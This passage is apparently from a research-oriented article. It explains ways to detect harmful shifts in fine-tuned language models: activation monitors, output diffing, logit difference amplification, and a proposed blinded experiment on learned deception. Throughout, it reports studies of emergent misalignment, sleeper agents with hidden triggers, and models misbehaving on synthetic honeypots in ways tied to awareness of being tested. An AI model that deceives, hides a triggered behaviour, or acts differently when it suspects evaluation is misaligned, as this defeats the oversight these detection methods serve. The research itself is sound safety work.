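The monitor detected changes well but rarely early. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps. On risky financial advice, Llama had the longest average lead, at 10 steps, which is the gap between neighbouring checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which needs few resources, to decide when to run a more resource-intensive behavioural test. All five of its false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold, so some may have been early warnings scored as errors.

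A second experiment shows why the size of an internal change is a poor warning sign of misalignment. The researchers trained the same models on either dangerous or harmless answers to identical questions about extreme sports. Harmless training moved the activations along the seven directions 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after harmless training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training. The monitor, which uses the pattern across all seven directions as well as the distance, flagged 0.9% of the safe checkpoints in this experiment and missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

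The detector also needs examples of the failure it is meant to detect. When the researchers fitted it without any of the harmful-advice datasets, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also left out the extreme sports data, it missed 68%. When they applied it to a larger Qwen model without refitting it, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. The company could compute directions for honesty and sycophancy in its old chatbot, but without earlier runs in which a reading had changed, it would not know how large a shift should cause concern.

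A model's internal activity on a prompt might also predict how it will behave in its answer. Anthropic tested this with the evaluation-awareness features of an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, sampling ten answers to each of the 100 synthetic honeypots. Among answers that did not mention the possibility of a test, the features' strength on the prompt predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance, even though subtracting some of these features had made misbehaviour more common.

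### What a comparison of outputs finds

Whether comparing internals reveals a change earlier also depends on how well the outputs are compared. The agents that could only chat did much worse than those with the Activation Difference Lens, but the chat-only agents had at most 50 prompts each, which is a weak form of output comparison.

Kempf and colleagues used a more systematic method. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, and a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. A program then groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis about what one model does more than the other. A judge model tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts. The researchers report how often the difference appears at all, which they call the hypothesis's frequency, and how often the hypothesis is right about which model shows it when it does appear,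 which they call its accuracy.

The second method runs both models' answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder, and looks for features that are active more often on one model's answers than on the other's. It doesn't need access to the internals of either model being compared. The two methods produced hypotheses of similar accuracy and frequency, but those from the autoencoder were more superficial. For example, where the first method reported that a model used tables to organise information, the second reported that it used more vertical bars and hyphens.

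Both methods detected the harmful advice in a version of Qwen 2.5 7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The harmful-advice hypothesis had an accuracy of 100% and a frequency of 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). The first method also showed that the answers had become much shorter, and the researchers confirmed that their average length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Delta-Crosscoder detected bad-advice training in Qwen too, but the auditors had to train a dictionary for each model.

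Kempf and colleagues then compared the stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of its successor and found several undocumented differences. The preview put tables in 13.9% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the stable version, and equations in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. The stable version was more conversational. This is close to the comparison the company needs, and it required only the ability to send prompts, but the findings concern format and style. A change in how a model applies a principle is unlikely to appear on ordinary prompts, as with the hidden assumption about the user's gender.

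A developer can also compare the scores that the two models give to each possible next token. Suppose that training on cake recipes raises the probability of "cake" from one in a million to one in ten thousand in the middle of an article about football. The word would still rarely appear there in sampled text, but its score would have risen by about $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$, which could be among the largest increases at that position. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues run both models over ordinary web text, record the tokens whose scores rose most at each position, and count how often each token recurs.

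They gave the resulting list to the same kind of agent that Minder and colleagues used. The agent did better with this list than with the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture they tried, from pure fine-tuning data to mixtures in which two thirds of the text was unrelated. On models with planted biases, one pass over general text turned up words related to more than a third of the biases. The method can also separate several subjects. For a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, it found one group of words for baking and another for programming. A further group consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, which reflected the headings in the training documents.

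These results weaken the case for comparing internal representations, because the final scores still carried a usable signal on the mixtures that made traces in the middle layers fade. Using that signal requires access to the scores of all tokens, which a company has for its own models but an outside auditor may not have.

### Amplifying small differences

A list of words such as "great" and "impressive" would not tell the company what its new chatbot does with a weak business plan. Logit difference amplification, which Aranguri and McGrath proposed, produces whole answers in which the change is exaggerated. At each step, a program computes the next-token scores $\ell$ of both versions and samples from

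$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}}\right).$$

It adds the sampled token to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation is equivalent to multiplying each token's new probability by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^\alpha$ and rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the probability of the word that opens a flattering answer has risen from one in a million to one in ten thousand. With $\alpha = 1$, the word's weight is $0.0001 \times 100 = 0.01$, so the program samples it about once in a hundred attempts. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the program samples it about once in 2,500. With $\alpha = 2$, it weighs as much as all other words together and opens about half of the answers. But with $\alpha = 2$, a word whose probability rose merely by chance from one in a hundred million to one in a million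 also appears about once in a hundred attempts, and the text may stop making sense.

Aranguri and McGrath tested the method on three small or medium-sized open models.

| Test | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after training with 5% bad medical advice (one prompt) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a reinforcement learning run (one prompt) | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
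| A sleeper agent's hostile phrase without its trigger (varied prompts) | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the reinforcement learning run, the amplified difference pointed to the problem after 5% of training, when ordinary sampling still showed no compliance. Ordinary sampling showed a compliance rate of 1 in 300 after 30% of the run, and the finished model, OLMo 2 1B, complied with the request in 1 of 100 answers. The early warning came from outputs, without any dictionary or direction. But the published result covers only one prompt, a fairly mild request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party. Measuring how often such a warning is false would also require prompts on which the amplified model complied and the finished model never did.

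Amplification exaggerates by design, so Aranguri and McGrath warn that it cannot measure how common a behaviour is. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem by using the ratio of an answer's probability under amplification to its probability under the ordinary model. Researchers need this ratio to estimate how often the behaviour occurs without amplification, and it can be calculated as the amplified answer is generated. According to the paper, the same $\alpha$ shifts different fine-tuned models by different amounts, so comparing two updates at $\alpha = 1$ would be misleading. KL divergence from the starting model is a better common scale.

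The method may save less work than the most striking cases suggest. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) tested a related technique, which tilts a model's next-token scores to elicit a chosen behaviour, on six combinations of model and behaviour. Matching one tilted answer took between 11 and 898 ordinary samples, with a median of 48.5, and enough ordinary samples always reached the same score. Kocher and colleagues note that amplification may also fail entirely if the relevant words are so unlikely that the strength needed to sample them would make the text incoherent.

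### A blinded test

Comparing outputs takes few resources but covers only the prompts that somebody tries. Its findings need little interpretation because the faults are visible in the answers, as when a model praises a weak plan. Internal signals can reveal a change when a standard test shows none, but researchers identified most of these signals by studying models they already knew misbehaved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, with a known and easily reproduced behaviour after brief, narrow training. They leave open whether the approach can find problems before they appear.

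*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes tracking both internal measures and behaviour throughout fine-tuning and comparing the results with those from matched harmless runs. Such an experiment could settle the company's question only if the people comparing the models also didn't know what had changed.

An organiser could fine-tune 120 copies of one chatbot without changing its written rules. Forty copies would learn a narrower reading of "do not deceive the user" from training data in which some misleading omissions are treated as acceptable, at doses from 1% to 50%. Another 40 would train on answers matched in length, style and subject that keep the original reading. The last 40 would repeat the chatbot's most recent round of training with the data in a different order. Copies in the first two groups would also train on much unrelated data, because training only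 on narrow data can leave unrealistically clear traces. Some copies in these two groups would learn through rewards instead of examples.

Two teams would then receive the checkpoints of each run in order, one at a time, without knowing that the experiment concerned deception. One team could use the model's weights and activations, and the other could use only its answers and next-token scores. Both would have the same prompts, computing budget and working hours. After each checkpoint, each team would have to write down whether the model had changed in a way that mattered and, if so, in what kind of case. "It no longer mentions missing costs unless the user asks" would count as a correct answer, but "something to do with business" would be too vague.

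A third group, which knows the key, would measure the behaviour itself. It could sample 1,000 answers to each of 100 omissions that people had already judged, and decide in advance to count a reading as changed once misleading answers rise by 5 percentage points. To catch much rarer changes, it could also record the first checkpoint at which misleading answers are clearly more common than in the harmless runs.

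The scoring has to include false alarms, because a team that raises an alarm at every checkpoint is always early. Even a method that wrongly flags only 2% of safe checkpoints will raise at least one false alarm in about 23% of unchanged runs with 13 checkpoints, if its errors are independent. Both teams should therefore use separate practice runs to set thresholds at which they expect false alarms in, say, 5% of unchanged runs, and the organiser should check whether that rate holds in the real test.

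For each run with a changed reading, the organiser would record which team first described the change correctly. If the team with access to internals came first in 28 of the 40 runs and the other team in 12, equally fast teams would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. But the team with access could also win because internals make it easier to detect answers that have already begun to change. To show that internals change before behaviour, its alarms would also have to come before the first change that the third group could measure in its 100,000 answers per checkpoint.
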